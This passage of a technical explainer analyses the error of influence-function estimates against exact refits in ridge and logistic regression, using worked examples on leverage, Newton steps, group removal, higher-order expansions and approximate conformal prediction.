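and the influence estimate keeps only the 1. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, prove that a Taylor approximation of order $k$ in the point's weight keeps the first $k$ terms. Its relative error is then $h_i^k$. At a leverage of 0.1, the second-order approximation is off by 1% instead of 10%, but at a leverage of 0.9 it is still off by 81%.

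### The average error

The leverages have a simple sum. Since $x_i^\top A^{-1}x_i$ is the trace of $A^{-1}x_i x_i^\top$, adding over the training set gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^n h_i = \operatorname{tr}(A^{-1}X^\top X) = \sum_{j=1}^d \frac{s_j}{s_j+\lambda},$$

where $s_1,\dots,s_d$ are the eigenvalues of $X^\top X$. This sum is the model's effective degrees of freedom. Each direction in the feature space adds a number between 0 and 1. It adds almost 1 if the data supply far more curvature there than $\lambda$ does, and almost nothing if they supply far less. Hastie shows that the same fractions are the factors by which ridge regression shrinks the fitted values along each direction.

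The average relative error of the influence estimate is therefore the effective degrees of freedom divided by $n$. Without a penalty, this is $d/n$ if the features are linearly independent. With more parameters than points, the effective degrees of freedom can approach $n$ as $\lambda$ goes to zero. The average relative error then approaches 100%, so the influence estimate predicts almost none of the change.

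A balanced design makes the dependence on $n$, $d$ and $\lambda$ explicit. Suppose $X^\top X = nI$, so that the features are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1. Every $s_j$ equals $n$, the effective degrees of freedom are $dn/(n+\lambda)$, and the average leverage is

$$\bar h = \frac{d}{n+\lambda} .$$

The absolute error follows from the size of the effect. In this design the squared length of $x_i$ averages $d$, so a typical point has $\|x_i\| \approx \sqrt d$. With $A = (n+\lambda)I$ and a small $\lambda$, removing the point moves the parameters by about $\sqrt d\,|e_i|/n$. The relative error is about $d/n$, and multiplying the two gives

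$$\text{absolute error} \approx \frac{\sqrt d\,|e_i|}{n}\cdot\frac{d}{n} = \frac{d^{3/2}|e_i|}{n^2} .$$

The table works this out for $d = 10$ and a point with average leverage and a residual of 1.

| $n$ | $\lambda$ | Effective degrees of freedom | Relative error | Actual change | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 10% | 0.0351 | 0.00351 |
| 100 | 100 | 5 | 5% | 0.0166 | 0.00083 |
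| 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 1% | 0.0032 | 0.00003 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 9.1 | 0.9% | 0.0029 | 0.00003 |

With no penalty, ten times as much data makes the effect of the point 11 times smaller and the error 110 times smaller.

Regularisation is a more expensive way to get the same accuracy. A penalty of 100 halves the relative error for 100 points but hardly matters for 1,000. Bringing the error down to 1% with only 100 points would take $\lambda = 900$, and in this design that shrinks every coefficient to a tenth of its least-squares value. (In models whose curvature changes with the parameters, $\lambda$ has other effects as well.)

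The rate $d^{3/2}/n^2$ also appears in logistic regression. Rubinstein and Hopkins proved that, when the features are normally distributed and $d$ is well below $\sqrt n$, the average distance between the influence estimate and the Newton-step estimate for one removed point has this order, up to logarithmic factors.

### One outlying point

An individual point can have high leverage even when the average leverage is low. For example, suppose a regression with one feature, no intercept and no penalty is fitted to 10,001 points. Ten thousand of them have $x = 1$ or $x = -1$, and the slope fitted to those alone is 1. The remaining point has $x = 100$ and $y = 300$.

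That point supplies $100^2 = 10{,}000$ of the total curvature of 20,000, so its leverage is 0.5, compared with an average of about 0.0001. The slope fitted to all the data is $(10{,}000 + 30{,}000)/20{,}000 = 2$, and the outlier's residual is $300 - 200 = 100$. The influence estimate of the change in slope from removing the outlier is $-100\cdot100/20{,}000 = -0.5$, which gives a predicted slope of 1.5, whereas the actual slope after removal is 1.

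Adding ordinary data would reduce this outlier's leverage, to about 1% with a million ordinary points. But larger datasets also tend to contain more extreme values, and a point at $x = 1{,}000$ among those million would again have a leverage of 0.5. For the relative error to vanish at every point as $n$ grows, the largest leverage has to go to zero, not just the average.

Adding ordinary data does not always reduce the error. Suppose a feature equals 3 for one point and 0 for all the others, as can happen when a word occurs in only one document. Let the point's other features be 0, its outcome 10, and $\lambda = 1$. The point's leverage is $3^2/(3^2+1) = 0.9$, which does not depend on $n$. The fitted coefficient is $3\cdot10/10 = 3$. Removing the point changes the coefficient to 0, because only the penalty still acts on it. The residual is 1, so the influence estimate of the change is $-3\cdot1/10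 = -0.3$, which would leave the coefficient at 2.7. Non-zero values in the point's other features could only raise its leverage.

Points with high leverage need not be rare. Tipton compared designs with 100 observations, 10 features and an intercept, for which the average leverage is 0.11. Skewed features raised the largest leverage up to 0.68, and for a point like that, the influence estimate would capture less than a third of the effect. In a real dataset of smartphone behaviour that Tipton analysed, 74% of the candidate features were strongly skewed. The problem is worse for an observation that is the only member of its category, because its leverage is 1 without a penalty.

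Uneven leverage can also make influence estimates rank points in the wrong order. Suppose the estimates for two points are 1.0 and 0.8, and their leverages are 0.05 and 0.5. The actual effects are 1.05 and 1.6, so the point with the smaller estimate has the larger effect. Hu and colleagues use this to dispute the common view that influence functions are accurate in linear models. They prove that, in a family of regression problems with two noisy points of unequal leverage, some choice of noise gives the wrong point the largest influence estimate. They also note that the estimates can correlate well with the actual effects across the dataset and still be misleading about extreme points, which are often the ones an analyst wants to find.

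### Leave-one-out cross-validation

The exact formula for the parameters also gives the error on the left-out point:

$$y_i - x_i^\top\hat\theta_{-i} = e_i + \frac{h_i e_i}{1-h_i} = \frac{e_i}{1-h_i} .$$

Squaring and summing these errors gives PRESS, the prediction sum of squares, which Tipton credits to a 1974 paper by David Allen:

$$\text{PRESS} = \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{e_i^2}{(1-h_i)^2} .$$

Hastie gives a second derivation of the left-out error that needs no matrix identity. The model fitted without point $i$ predicts $y_i^*$ for $x_i$. Adding the point back with outcome $y_i^*$ doesn't change the fitted model, because the model already fits that point perfectly. Changing the outcome to the true $y_i$ then changes the fitted value at $x_i$ by $h_i(y_i - y_i^*)$, which leaves a residual of $e_i = (1-h_i)(y_i - y_i^*)$.

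*Generalized Cross-Validation as a Method for Choosing a Good Ridge Parameter* (Golub, Heath and Wahba, 1979) replaces each leverage in the PRESS formula with the average leverage. This gives the same answer as PRESS when the leverages are equal, but it ignores the extra error that high-leverage points cause.

Influence functions give two other estimates of the leave-one-out error, and both are too low. One uses the estimated leave-one-out parameters to predict the left-out point, which gives a residual of $e_i(1+h_i)$ instead of the exact $e_i/(1-h_i)$. This is the exact residual multiplied by $1-h_i^2$, so each squared error is too small unless the leverage $h_i$ or the residual $e_i$ is zero.

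The chain rule gives a simpler version, in which the squared error rises from $e_i^2$ to $e_i^2(1+2h_i)$. Eaton (2024), in *Influence functions and regularity tangents for efficient active learning*, describes this kind of estimate as the training error plus a "summed self-influence". *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) splits the exact rise, for regression without a penalty, into

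$$\frac{2e_i^2h_i}{1-h_i} + \frac{e_i^2h_i^2}{(1-h_i)^2} .$$

The chain-rule version leaves out the division by $1-h_i$ in the first term and drops the second term, which comes from the curvature of the loss.

The next table compares the expected errors per point for $n = 100$, no penalty and equal leverages. It assumes that the linear model is correct and that the noise in the outcomes has variance 1.

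| $d$ | Training error | Chain rule | Estimated parameters | Exact leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.08 | 1.09 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 2.00 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 10.00 |

With 10 features, the two influence versions recover 85% to 90% of the gap between the training error and the exact leave-one-out error. With 50 features, they recover 33% and 42%. If only the first feature is related to the outcome, each further feature makes the model worse at predicting new data, and the exact leave-one-out error rises. But an analyst relying on either influence version would choose the model with 90 features.

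The same bias can lead to a bad choice of $\lambda$. Golub and colleagues considered an extreme case in which every point has a feature of its own, such as a word that occurs in only one document. The model fitted without a point then predicts 0 for it, so PRESS equals $\sum_i y_i^2$ at every $\lambda$ and can't be used to choose a penalty. The residual from the estimated parameters is $y_i(1-h_i^2)$, which goes to zero as $\lambda$ does. Minimising PRESS computed from these residuals would therefore remove the penalty.

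When there are more features than points and $K = XX^\top$ is invertible, $e_i$ and $1-h_i$ both go to zero as $\lambda$ goes to zero, but Hastie shows that their ratio, the exact leave-one-out error, approaches the finite value $(K^{-1}y)_i/(K^{-1})_{ii}$.

For ridge regression, dividing each influence estimate by $1-h_i$ makes it exact. This takes little extra computation, because the leverage $h_i$ needs only the vector $A^{-1}x_i$, which the estimate already uses. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, apply the same correction to logistic regression, where the leverage becomes $p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i$ and $p_i$ is the predicted probability of one of the two classes. The result is the Newton-step estimate, which is not exact because the curvature of the logistic loss changes with the parameters.

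## Where does the error come from when the loss is not a square?

In ridge regression, dividing the influence estimate by $1-h_i$ makes it exact. In logistic regression, or with any other non-quadratic loss, the curvature also changes as the fit moves to its new minimum, and the leverage $h_i$ does not measure the resulting error.

### Three Hessians

Write $F_{-i} = F - \ell_i$ for the objective without point $i$. Its slope is $-g_i$ at the old parameters and zero at the refit. Along the straight line between them, the slope changes by the average Hessian times the distance moved, so

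$$\tilde H_{-i}\,(\hat\theta_{-i}-\hat\theta) = g_i, \qquad \tilde H_{-i} = \int_0^1 \nabla^2 F_{-i}\big(\hat\theta + t(\hat\theta_{-i}-\hat\theta)\big)\,dt .$$

This equation is exact, but we can't use it to compute the refit, because the average Hessian $\tilde H_{-i}$ depends on where the line ends, which is the refit itself. Both approximations replace $\tilde H_{-i}$ with a Hessian that we can compute at $\hat\theta$.

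| Change in parameters | Hessian | Points included | Where it is evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence estimate | $H$ | all | old parameters |
| Newton-step estimate | $H_{-i} = H - \nabla^2\ell_i(\hat\theta)$ | all but $i$ | old parameters |
| Actual refit | $\tilde H_{-i}$ | all but $i$ | average along the way |

Newton's method replaces a function with the quadratic with the same slope and curvature at the current point, then moves to that quadratic's minimum. The Newton-step estimate takes one such step on $F_{-i}$, starting from $\hat\theta$.

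Koh and colleagues use this estimate to split the error of the influence estimate into two gaps:

$$\hat\theta_{-i} - \hat\theta_{\text{influence}} = \big(\hat\theta_{-i} - \hat\theta_{\text{Newton}}\big) + \big(\hat\theta_{\text{Newton}} - \hat\theta_{\text{influence}}\big) .$$

The influence estimate differs from the Newton step because removing a point changes the Hessian at the current parameters. The Hessian changes again as the parameters move to the new minimum, which is why the Newton step differs from the refit. This second difference comes only from third and higher derivatives of the loss, so it is zero for a quadratic loss.

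Which gap is larger depends on the model. When one point is removed from the logistic regressions of Rubinstein and Hopkins, the average refit–Newton gap is of order $d/n^2$ and the average Newton–influence gap is of order $d^{3/2}/n^2$. The removed point's curvature is therefore the main source of error when there are many parameters, but the two gaps are comparable when there is only one.

### A model with only an intercept

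The smallest logistic regression has no features, just one parameter $\theta$ that sets the same predicted probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ for every point. Suppose $m$ of the $n$ training points are positive and there is no penalty. The fitted probability is then $m/n$, and $\hat\theta = \ln\frac{m}{n-m}$. Removing one positive replaces $m$ with $m-1$, so the parameter changes by exactly

$$\ln\frac{m-1}{n-m} - \ln\frac{m}{n-m} = \ln\Big(1-\frac1m\Big) .$$

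A positive point has gradient $-(1-p)$, and every point has curvature $p(1-p)$, so the Hessian is $H = np(1-p)$. The influence estimate of the change is $-(1-p)/(np(1-p)) = -1/m$. The Newton step uses the Hessian of the remaining $n-1$ points, which gives $-\frac{1}{m}/(1-\frac1n)$.

| $n$ | $m$ | Actual change | Influence estimate | Newton step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | −0.0513 | −0.0500 | −0.0505 |
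| 1,000 | 200 | −0.0050125 | −0.0050000 | −0.0050050 |
| 100 | 50 | −0.0202027 | −0.0200000 | −0.0202020 |
| 100 | 90 | −0.01117 | −0.01111 | −0.01122 |
| 10,000 | 5 | −0.2231 | −0.2000 | −0.2000 |
| 100 | 1 | no finite refit | −1 | −1.01 |

Between the first row and the second, $n$ and $m$ grow tenfold and the error of the influence estimate falls about a hundredfold, from 0.00129 to 0.0000125. The effect falls tenfold, so the relative error drops from 2.5% to 0.25%.

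The logarithm expands as $-\frac1m - \frac{1}{2m^2} - \frac{1}{3m^3} - \dots$, and the influence estimate keeps only the first term, so its relative error is about $1/(2m)$. The Newton step's error is roughly $|1-2p|$ times that of the influence estimate. This factor comes from the third derivative of the logistic loss, $p(1-p)(1-2p)$, which is zero at $p = 1/2$, so the Newton step is almost exact when half the points are positive. With 90 positives out of 100 it overshoots, because removing a positive moves $p$ towards 1/2, where the curvature is greater.

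Every point in this model has a leverage of $1/n$, which is a poor guide to the error when positives are rare. With 5 positives among 10,000 points, the leverage is 0.01%, but the influence estimate misses 10% of the change and the Newton step recovers almost none of that. The error here depends on the number of positives, so adding thousands more negatives would not reduce it.

In the last row, removing the only positive leaves only negative points, so the loss keeps falling as $\theta$ goes to minus infinity and the refit has no finite solution (any penalty on $\theta$ would give it one). The influence estimate is still −1, which lowers the predicted probability of a positive from 1% to 0.37%. Both values look ordinary, so the analyst cannot tell from them that the estimate is meaningless.

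### The Newton step for one point

Logistic regression is a generalised linear model. In these models a point's loss depends on the parameters only through the score $x_i^\top\theta$, so we can write it as $\phi_i(x_i^\top\theta)$. Least squares and Poisson regression, which predicts counts, also belong to this family. Point $i$ contributes $\phi_i''\,x_i x_i^\top$ to the Hessian, where $\phi_i''$ is the second derivative at the fitted score. This has the same form as in ridge regression with $\sqrt{\phi_i''}\,x_i$ in place of $x_i$, so the Sherman–Morrison identity gives

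$$H_{-i}^{-1}g_i = \frac{H^{-1}g_i}{1-h_i}, \qquad h_i = \phi_i''\; x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i .$$

For logistic regression $\phi_i'' = p_i(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of a positive.

This leverage, unlike leverage in ridge regression, depends on the outcomes through the fitted probabilities. A point with extreme features can have low leverage if its fitted probability is near 0 or 1, because $p_i(1-p_i)$ is then close to zero. If that prediction is wrong, the point has a large gradient despite its low leverage, and removing it may change the fit a lot. *Influence Measures for GLM Logit*, a worked example for the Python library statsmodels, contains two observations of roughly this kind. They have large residuals and the largest effect on the coefficients, but not large leverage, while the observation with the highest leverage has little effect. According to the same page, one-step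 estimates are usually accurate for small changes but too small for large ones.

As in ridge regression, the correction takes very little computation for single points. In 1981, Pregibon described his diagnostics for logistic regression, which use the usual output of the fitting procedure, as "essentially 'free for the asking'". Rodríguez explains in his notes on these models that refitting to convergence without each observation would take a lot of computation, but Pregibon's shortcut reuses the standard formula from linear regression.

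Stephenson, Udell and Broderick (2020) compare the two estimates for leave-one-out cross-validation in *Approximate Cross-Validation with Low-Rank Data in High Dimensions*. The Newton step tended to be more accurate in their experiments, and they suspect that people who fit generalised linear models should generally use it. They argue for keeping the influence estimate because it needs only one matrix inverse for any model and any set of removed points.

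### The Newton step for many groups

If we remove a group $T$ of $k$ points, the Newton step solves a linear system with the Hessian of the remaining points. The removal changes the Hessian in up to $k$ directions, so the correction is no longer division by a single number. For a small group, a generalisation of the Sherman–Morrison identity reduces the correction to a $k\times k$ system. Once $k$ is close to $d$, this is no faster than factoring a new $d\times d$ matrix, which takes time of order $d^3$.

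One such factorisation may take little computation compared with a refit, but each new group needs its own. The Dogfish dataset has 2,048 features, so $d^3$ is about 9 billion, and Koh and colleagues examined 1,700 groups per dataset. They left two of their six datasets out of the Newton-step comparison because of the computation required.

Influence estimates avoid this because they are additive. Once an analyst has computed $H^{-1}g_i$ for every point, the estimate for any group is the sum of its members' estimates. The ten points whose joint removal is estimated to raise a test prediction most are therefore the ten with the largest individual estimates. Newton steps are not additive, so the same search would have to try different combinations of points.

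The rescaled influence function of Rubinstein and Hopkins sums the corrected single-point estimates, which keeps it additive but ignores interactions between the removed points. Suppose a group consists of ten copies of one point, each with a leverage of 0.05 and an influence estimate of 1 for some prediction. The influence estimates sum to 10 and the rescaled estimates to about 10.5, but the Newton step gives $10/(1-0.5) = 20$, because the ten copies together supply half of the curvature in their direction.

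In their later paper, Rubinstein and Hopkins multiply the rescaled sum by $n/(n-k)$ because removing $k$ random points lowers the curvature by a fraction of about $k/n$ in every direction. This factor would make almost no difference for the ten copies in a dataset of thousands, since removing them lowers the curvature in only one direction.

### Predicting a loss instead of a score

A third error comes from the chain rule, which replaces a function $q$ of the parameters with its tangent at $\hat\theta$. If $q$ is the score of a test point, $x_{\text{test}}^\top\theta$, then $q$ is linear and the tangent is exact. If $q$ is the loss on the test point, the tangent leaves out a term that is approximately

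$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top\,\nabla^2 q(\hat\theta)\,\Delta ,$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in the parameters.

The intercept-only model with $n = 100$ and $m = 20$ shows all three errors. For a positive test point, whose loss is $-\ln p$, removing one positive training point raises the loss by 0.0412. The influence estimate is the slope of the test loss, −0.8, times the estimated change in the intercept, −0.05, which gives 0.0400. Taking the removed point's curvature out of the Hessian raises the estimate to 0.0404. Evaluating the test loss at the Newton-step parameters, instead of using its tangent, gives 0.0406. The remaining 0.0006 comes from the change in the Hessian between the original and refitted parameters.

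For a convex loss, the omitted term is never negative, so leaving it out makes the predicted rise smaller when a removal raises the test loss, as here, and the predicted fall larger when a removal lowers it. For a negative test point in the same model, the influence estimate is −0.0100, the Newton step gives −0.0099 and the actual change is −0.01005. The influence estimate happens to be closer because its errors partly cancel.

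Koh and colleagues suggest using a quantity with little curvature, such as the score, where possible. Otherwise, the analyst can compute the loss at the estimated parameters. This takes more computation, and it helped little in their experiments when $q$ was the loss on the removed points. For cross-validation, which needs that loss, they recommend the Newton step because it takes about as much computation as the influence estimate.

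### Is the estimate always too small?

The influence estimate of the parameter change was too small in every ridge example and in every row of the intercept-only table. Koh and colleagues proved that the estimate is too small in two settings, up to higher-order terms. In both proofs, they compare the influence estimate with the Newton step and treat the distance from the Newton step to the refit as a remainder of order $1/\lambda^3$.

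The first setting is self-loss, the total loss on the removed points. Let $g_T$ be the sum of their gradients and $B$ the sum of their Hessians. The influence estimate of the rise in self-loss is $g_T^\top H^{-1}g_T$, and the corresponding part of the Newton step is $g_T^\top(H-B)^{-1}g_T$. Removing convex losses can only lower the curvature, which makes the inverse larger, so the Newton term is at least as large as the influence estimate. The curvature of the self-loss adds to any difference between them. Koh and colleagues use this result to explain why earlier papers found that influence functions underestimate leave-one-out error.

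The other setting involves removing $k$ copies of one training point from a model such as logistic regression and estimating the change in a test point's score. The Newton step is then the influence estimate divided by $1-kh_i$. It has the same sign as the influence estimate and is between 1 and $1+\sigma_{\max}/\lambda$ times as large, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian without the penalty.

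The higher-order terms can reverse the conclusion, even for a single point. One example is a logistic regression with one feature, no intercept and no penalty, fitted to eleven points. Ten points have $x = 10$, nine of them positive and one negative, and the eleventh has $x = 1$ and is positive. The fitted parameter is 0.22476 with all eleven points and $\ln(9)/10 = 0.21972$ without the eleventh.

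| | Change in $\theta$ |
|---|---|
| Actual refit | −0.00503 |
| Influence estimate | −0.00512 |
| Newton step | −0.00514 |

The influence estimate is 1.8% too large, and the Newton step is slightly worse. Removing the eleventh point lowers $\theta$, which makes the model's predictions for the other ten less confident and raises their curvature. Those ten points have much larger features than the removed one, so their curvature rises by more than the small amount lost with the eleventh point.

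### The wrong sign for a group

When the removed points differ from each other, the influence estimate can have the wrong sign even in least squares, where the Newton step is exact. Take four points with two features and no penalty:

| Point | Features | Outcome | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 1 | 0.9 |
| B | (1, 0) | −3 | 0.1 |
| C | (0, 1) | 6 | 0.1 |
| D | (0, 3) | −2 | 0.9 |

The fit to all four points is $\hat\theta = (0,0)$, and the Hessian is 10 times the identity matrix. If we remove A and C, B and D determine the refit exactly, at $(-3, -0.67)$. The influence estimate is $(-0.3, -0.6)$. For a test point with features $(1,-1)$, the original prediction is 0 and the refit predicts $-3 + 0.67 = -2.33$, but the influence estimate gives $-0.3 + 0.6 = +0.3$.

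The estimate for each point alone has the right sign. Removing A lowers the test prediction and removing C raises it. But the estimate is only a tenth of the true effect for A and nine tenths for C, so C wrongly dominates the sum. Dividing each estimate by $1-h_i$ before adding them gives the exact answer here, because A and C share no features and do not interact.

Koh and colleagues built a larger counterexample for logistic regression, with 120 points, 60 features and $\lambda = 0.001$. For every pair of training points, they computed the parameter changes predicted by the influence estimate and the Newton step, and kept the 120 pairs for which the two directions differed most. They then solved for a test point that made the two predictions as close to uncorrelated as possible. For some pairs, the predictions had opposite signs. If the two parameter changes for a pair are not parallel,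 some test point will produce any chosen pair of values. Because they picked both the pairs and the test point to make the estimate fail, the example shows that failure is possible but not how often it happens.

### Higher-order expansions

Another way to reduce the error is to keep more terms of the Taylor series in the data weights. Giordano, Jordan and Broderick (2019), in *A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, derive every term by differentiating the zero-slope equation repeatedly. If $u = H^{-1}g_i$ is the influence estimate of the change from removing point $i$, the second-order term is

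$$H^{-1}\,\nabla^2\ell_i(\hat\theta)\,u \;-\; \tfrac12\,H^{-1}\,\nabla^3F(\hat\theta)[u,u] ,$$

where $\nabla^3F[u,u]$ is the vector obtained by applying the array of third derivatives to $u$ twice. The first part corrects for the curvature of the removed point, and the second for the change in curvature as the parameters move. In the intercept-only model the two add up to $-1/(2m^2)$, the second term of the logarithm. For $n = 100$ and $m = 20$, the second-order estimate is −0.05125, much closer to the actual −0.05129 than the Newton step's −0.05051.

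Giordano and colleagues prove that, with $n$ training points, the error of an expansion of order $k$ is at most of order $n^{-(k+1)}$ for every left-out point. They assume that the number of parameters is fixed, the average loss stays strongly convex near the fit, and the derivatives of the individual losses stay bounded as $n$ grows. The influence estimate is the case $k=1$, so its error is at most of order $1/n^2$, and each further term shrinks the bound by another factor of $n$. If the derivatives have only a finite mean square, so that a few points may be extreme, the bound for the worst point weakens to order $n^{-(k+1)/2}$.

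All the terms reuse the same factorisation of $H$. The array of third derivatives has $d^3$ entries, but automatic differentiation can compute its product with given vectors without storing the array. These products have to be computed again for each new set of removed points.

Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, apply a second-order expansion to groups. They note that the second-order term grows with the square of the fraction of the data removed, so it matters far more for a large group than for one point. They simplify the formula by assuming that the third derivative of the loss is small, which they report is approximately true in their classification experiments. The assumption fails when one class is rare. In the intercept-only model, their formula gives the same answer as the Newton step, so with 5 positives among 10,000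 points it still misses 10% of the change. The full second-order term would reduce the error to 1.4% ($-0.2200$ against $-0.2231$).

Adding more terms to the series does not help when there is only one positive example. The terms are $-1, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac13, \dots$, and their sum diverges, as does the refitted parameter.

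## Is the approximation as good for adding a point as for removing one?

For a typical point, the influence estimate is about as accurate for an addition as for a removal. For an unusual point, it can be far less accurate for an addition. In ridge regression, the estimate understates the effect of a removal by at most 100%, but it can overstate the effect of an addition by any percentage.

### The exact result for ridge regression

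Suppose a new point has features $x$ and outcome $y$, and the current model's prediction misses by $e = y - x^\top\hat\theta$. With $\lambda$ held fixed, the new point adds $xx^\top$ to the Hessian $A = X^\top X + \lambda I$ and $xy$ to $X^\top y$, so the refit satisfies

$$(A + xx^\top)\,\hat\theta_+ = X^\top y + xy .$$

Subtracting $(A+xx^\top)\hat\theta$ from both sides leaves $(A+xx^\top)(\hat\theta_+-\hat\theta) = xe$. The Sherman–Morrison identity then gives

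$$\hat\theta_+ - \hat\theta = \frac{A^{-1}x\,e}{1+h}, \qquad h = x^\top A^{-1}x .$$

*Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence* (Tailor, Correia and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula. The influence estimate, $A^{-1}xe$, is $1+h$ times the actual change, so its relative error is exactly $h$.

The approximation overestimates how far the parameters move when a point is added, but underestimates it when a point is removed. Extra curvature makes the parameters move less, and both estimates use the Hessian of the original data, which leaves out an added point's curvature and still includes a removed point's.

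For a training point, $h_i$ is the leverage and stays below 1. For a new point, $h$ has no upper limit because $A$ does not yet include the point, and $h$ grows with the square of the point's distance from the origin. After the point is added, its leverage is $h/(1+h)$. The table uses the earlier balanced design, with 100 points, 10 uncorrelated features and no penalty, and adds a point for which the model's prediction is off by 1.

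| Distance of new point from origin | $h$ | Actual change in parameters | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0.1 | 0.0287 | 0.0316 |
| 3 times typical | 0.9 | 0.0499 | 0.0949 |
| 10 times typical | 10 | 0.0287 | 0.3162 |

The typical point and the most remote one have the same actual effect, but the estimate for the remote one is ten times as large.

The approximation can be badly wrong about the new point's own fitted value. Refitting closes a fraction $h/(1+h)$ of the gap between prediction and outcome, so it never overshoots. The influence estimate moves the prediction by $h$ times that gap, so it overshoots when $h>1$. When $h>2$, the estimated model fits the new point worse than the original model did.

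More data of the same kind lowers $h$. With 10,000 points in the balanced design, the most remote point in the table would have $h = 0.1$. But more data does not help if the new point has a feature that was zero in all the existing data, such as a new word. Suppose that feature equals 3, the outcome is 10, the other features are zero and $\lambda = 1$. Then $h = 9$ however large the dataset is, and the estimated coefficient is 30, while refitting gives 3.

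### Adding a point and taking it away again

The estimated effects of adding a point and removing it cancel if an analyst computes both at the original fit, with the same gradient and Hessian, but not if the analyst updates the model in between, as someone maintaining a model over time would.

Adding an outlier at $x = 100$, $y = 300$ to the earlier regression, which has 10,000 points at $x = 1$ or $x = -1$ and a fitted slope of 1, gives $h = 1$ and $e = 200$. The influence estimate of the new slope is 3, whereas refitting gives 2. The line with slope 3 passes exactly through the outlier, so the outlier's gradient there is zero. If we then estimate the effect of removing the outlier, starting from a slope of 3, the slope stays at 3 instead of returning to 1.

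The removal undoes a fraction $(1-h)/(1+h)$ of the estimated addition, which is 82% for $h = 0.1$. For $h > 1$ the fraction is negative, so the removal moves the parameters further from where they started.

### Logistic regression

The intercept-only logistic model behaves similarly. Adding one positive to a dataset that has $m$ of them changes the parameter by $\ln(1+\frac1m)$, and the influence estimate is $\frac1m$. The estimate is 2.5% too large for $m = 20$, 10% too large for $m = 5$ and 44% too large for $m = 1$. When $m = 1$, the change from adding a positive is still finite, but the change from removing the only positive is infinite.

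The influence estimate can also be too small for adding a point, because the curvature at the other points changes too. In the earlier example with eleven points, the estimate was slightly too large for removing the eleventh. For adding that point to the other ten, the estimate is 0.00495, which is 1.7% smaller than the actual change of 0.00503.

### Full conformal prediction

Full conformal prediction is one method that needs a very large number of added-point refits. It gives a set of possible labels for a test input, and the set contains the true label with a probability the analyst chooses, say 90%. The guarantee holds even if the model is wrong, as long as the data points are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

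The method tries each candidate label in turn, adding the test input to the training set with that label and scoring how badly each of the $n+1$ points fits with the rest. In the "deleted" version, a point's score is its loss under a model fitted to the other $n$ points. The candidate label's p-value is the share of the $n+1$ scores that are at least as large as the test point's, and the label enters the prediction set if its p-value exceeds the permitted error rate $\varepsilon$. When the candidate label is the true one, the test point's score is equally likely to have any rank, so the method wrongly rejects the label with probability at most $\varepsilon$.

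The "ordinary" version scores all the points with one refit per candidate label, while the deleted version needs $n+1$ refits per label. For 100 test points, two classes and 1,000 training points, the deleted version takes about 200,000 refits.

Abad, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction at Scale via Influence Functions*, replace all of these with influence estimates from one fit. To score training point $i$ they add the candidate and remove point $i$:

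$$\tilde\theta = \hat\theta - H^{-1}g_{\text{new}} + H^{-1}g_i .$$

Their indirect version evaluates the loss $\ell_i$ at $\tilde\theta$. Their direct version applies the chain rule and estimates the score as

$$a_i = \ell_i(\hat\theta) - g_i^\top H^{-1}g_{\text{new}} + g_i^\top H^{-1}g_i .$$

For the candidate itself, the two corrections cancel, which leaves its loss under the original model. Full conformal prediction would give it exactly the same score, so all the error is in the scores of the training points. On a simulated problem of the size just described, with 50 features, full conformal prediction took about five days and the approximation took less than an hour.

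### How the error depends on n and λ

Abad and colleagues prove that the error in each score is at most of order $1/n$. In a well-behaved model the effect of one point is also of order $1/n$, so this rate alone would not justify the correction. The bound is loose because it allows for the largest gradient growing like $\sqrt n$. It is based on a removal result by Giordano and colleagues, which gives an error bound of order $1/n^2$ when gradients are bounded.

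For the direct version, the proof relies on a conjecture that, for convex losses, the direct estimate is never less accurate than the indirect one. Simulations with logistic regression supported this, but least squares provides a counterexample. Suppose the candidate lies exactly on the fitted surface, and a training point has a residual of 1 and a leverage of 0.5 both with and without the candidate. The exact score is 2, the indirect estimate is 1.125 and the direct estimate is 1. The rate can still hold without the conjecture, because the two estimates differ only by the curvature of the loss over a step of order $1/n$. If that curvature is bounded, the difference is of order $1/n^2$.

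The other weak point is that the proof bounds the error of removing the candidate from a model fitted with it, whereas the algorithm adds the candidate to a model fitted without it. In ridge regression the relative error is $h/(1+h)$ for removal and $h$ for addition. These are nearly equal for a typical test input, but the addition error can be many times larger for an input far from the training data.

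For the effect of regularisation, Abad and colleagues extend the result of Koh and colleagues on self-loss. Let $s_i = g_i^\top H^{-1}g_i$ be the estimated rise in point $i$'s loss from its own removal, and let $\sigma_{\max}$ be the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian without the penalty. Ignoring terms of order $1/\lambda^3$, the exact score lies between

$$a_i \quad\text{and}\quad a_i + \Big(\frac{3\sigma_{\max}}{2\lambda} + \frac{\sigma_{\max}^2}{2\lambda^2}\Big)s_i .$$

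The paper prints the two limits in the opposite order, which conflicts with its definition of influence, under which a point's effect on its own loss is negative. The range is $2s_i$ wide when $\lambda = \sigma_{\max}$ and about $0.16s_i$ wide when $\lambda$ is ten times larger.

This result assumes that the influence estimate for the added point is accurate, so it covers only the removal. In ridge regression, a larger $\lambda$ also improves the approximation for the addition, because $h$ is at most $\|x\|^2/\lambda$.

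### The experiments

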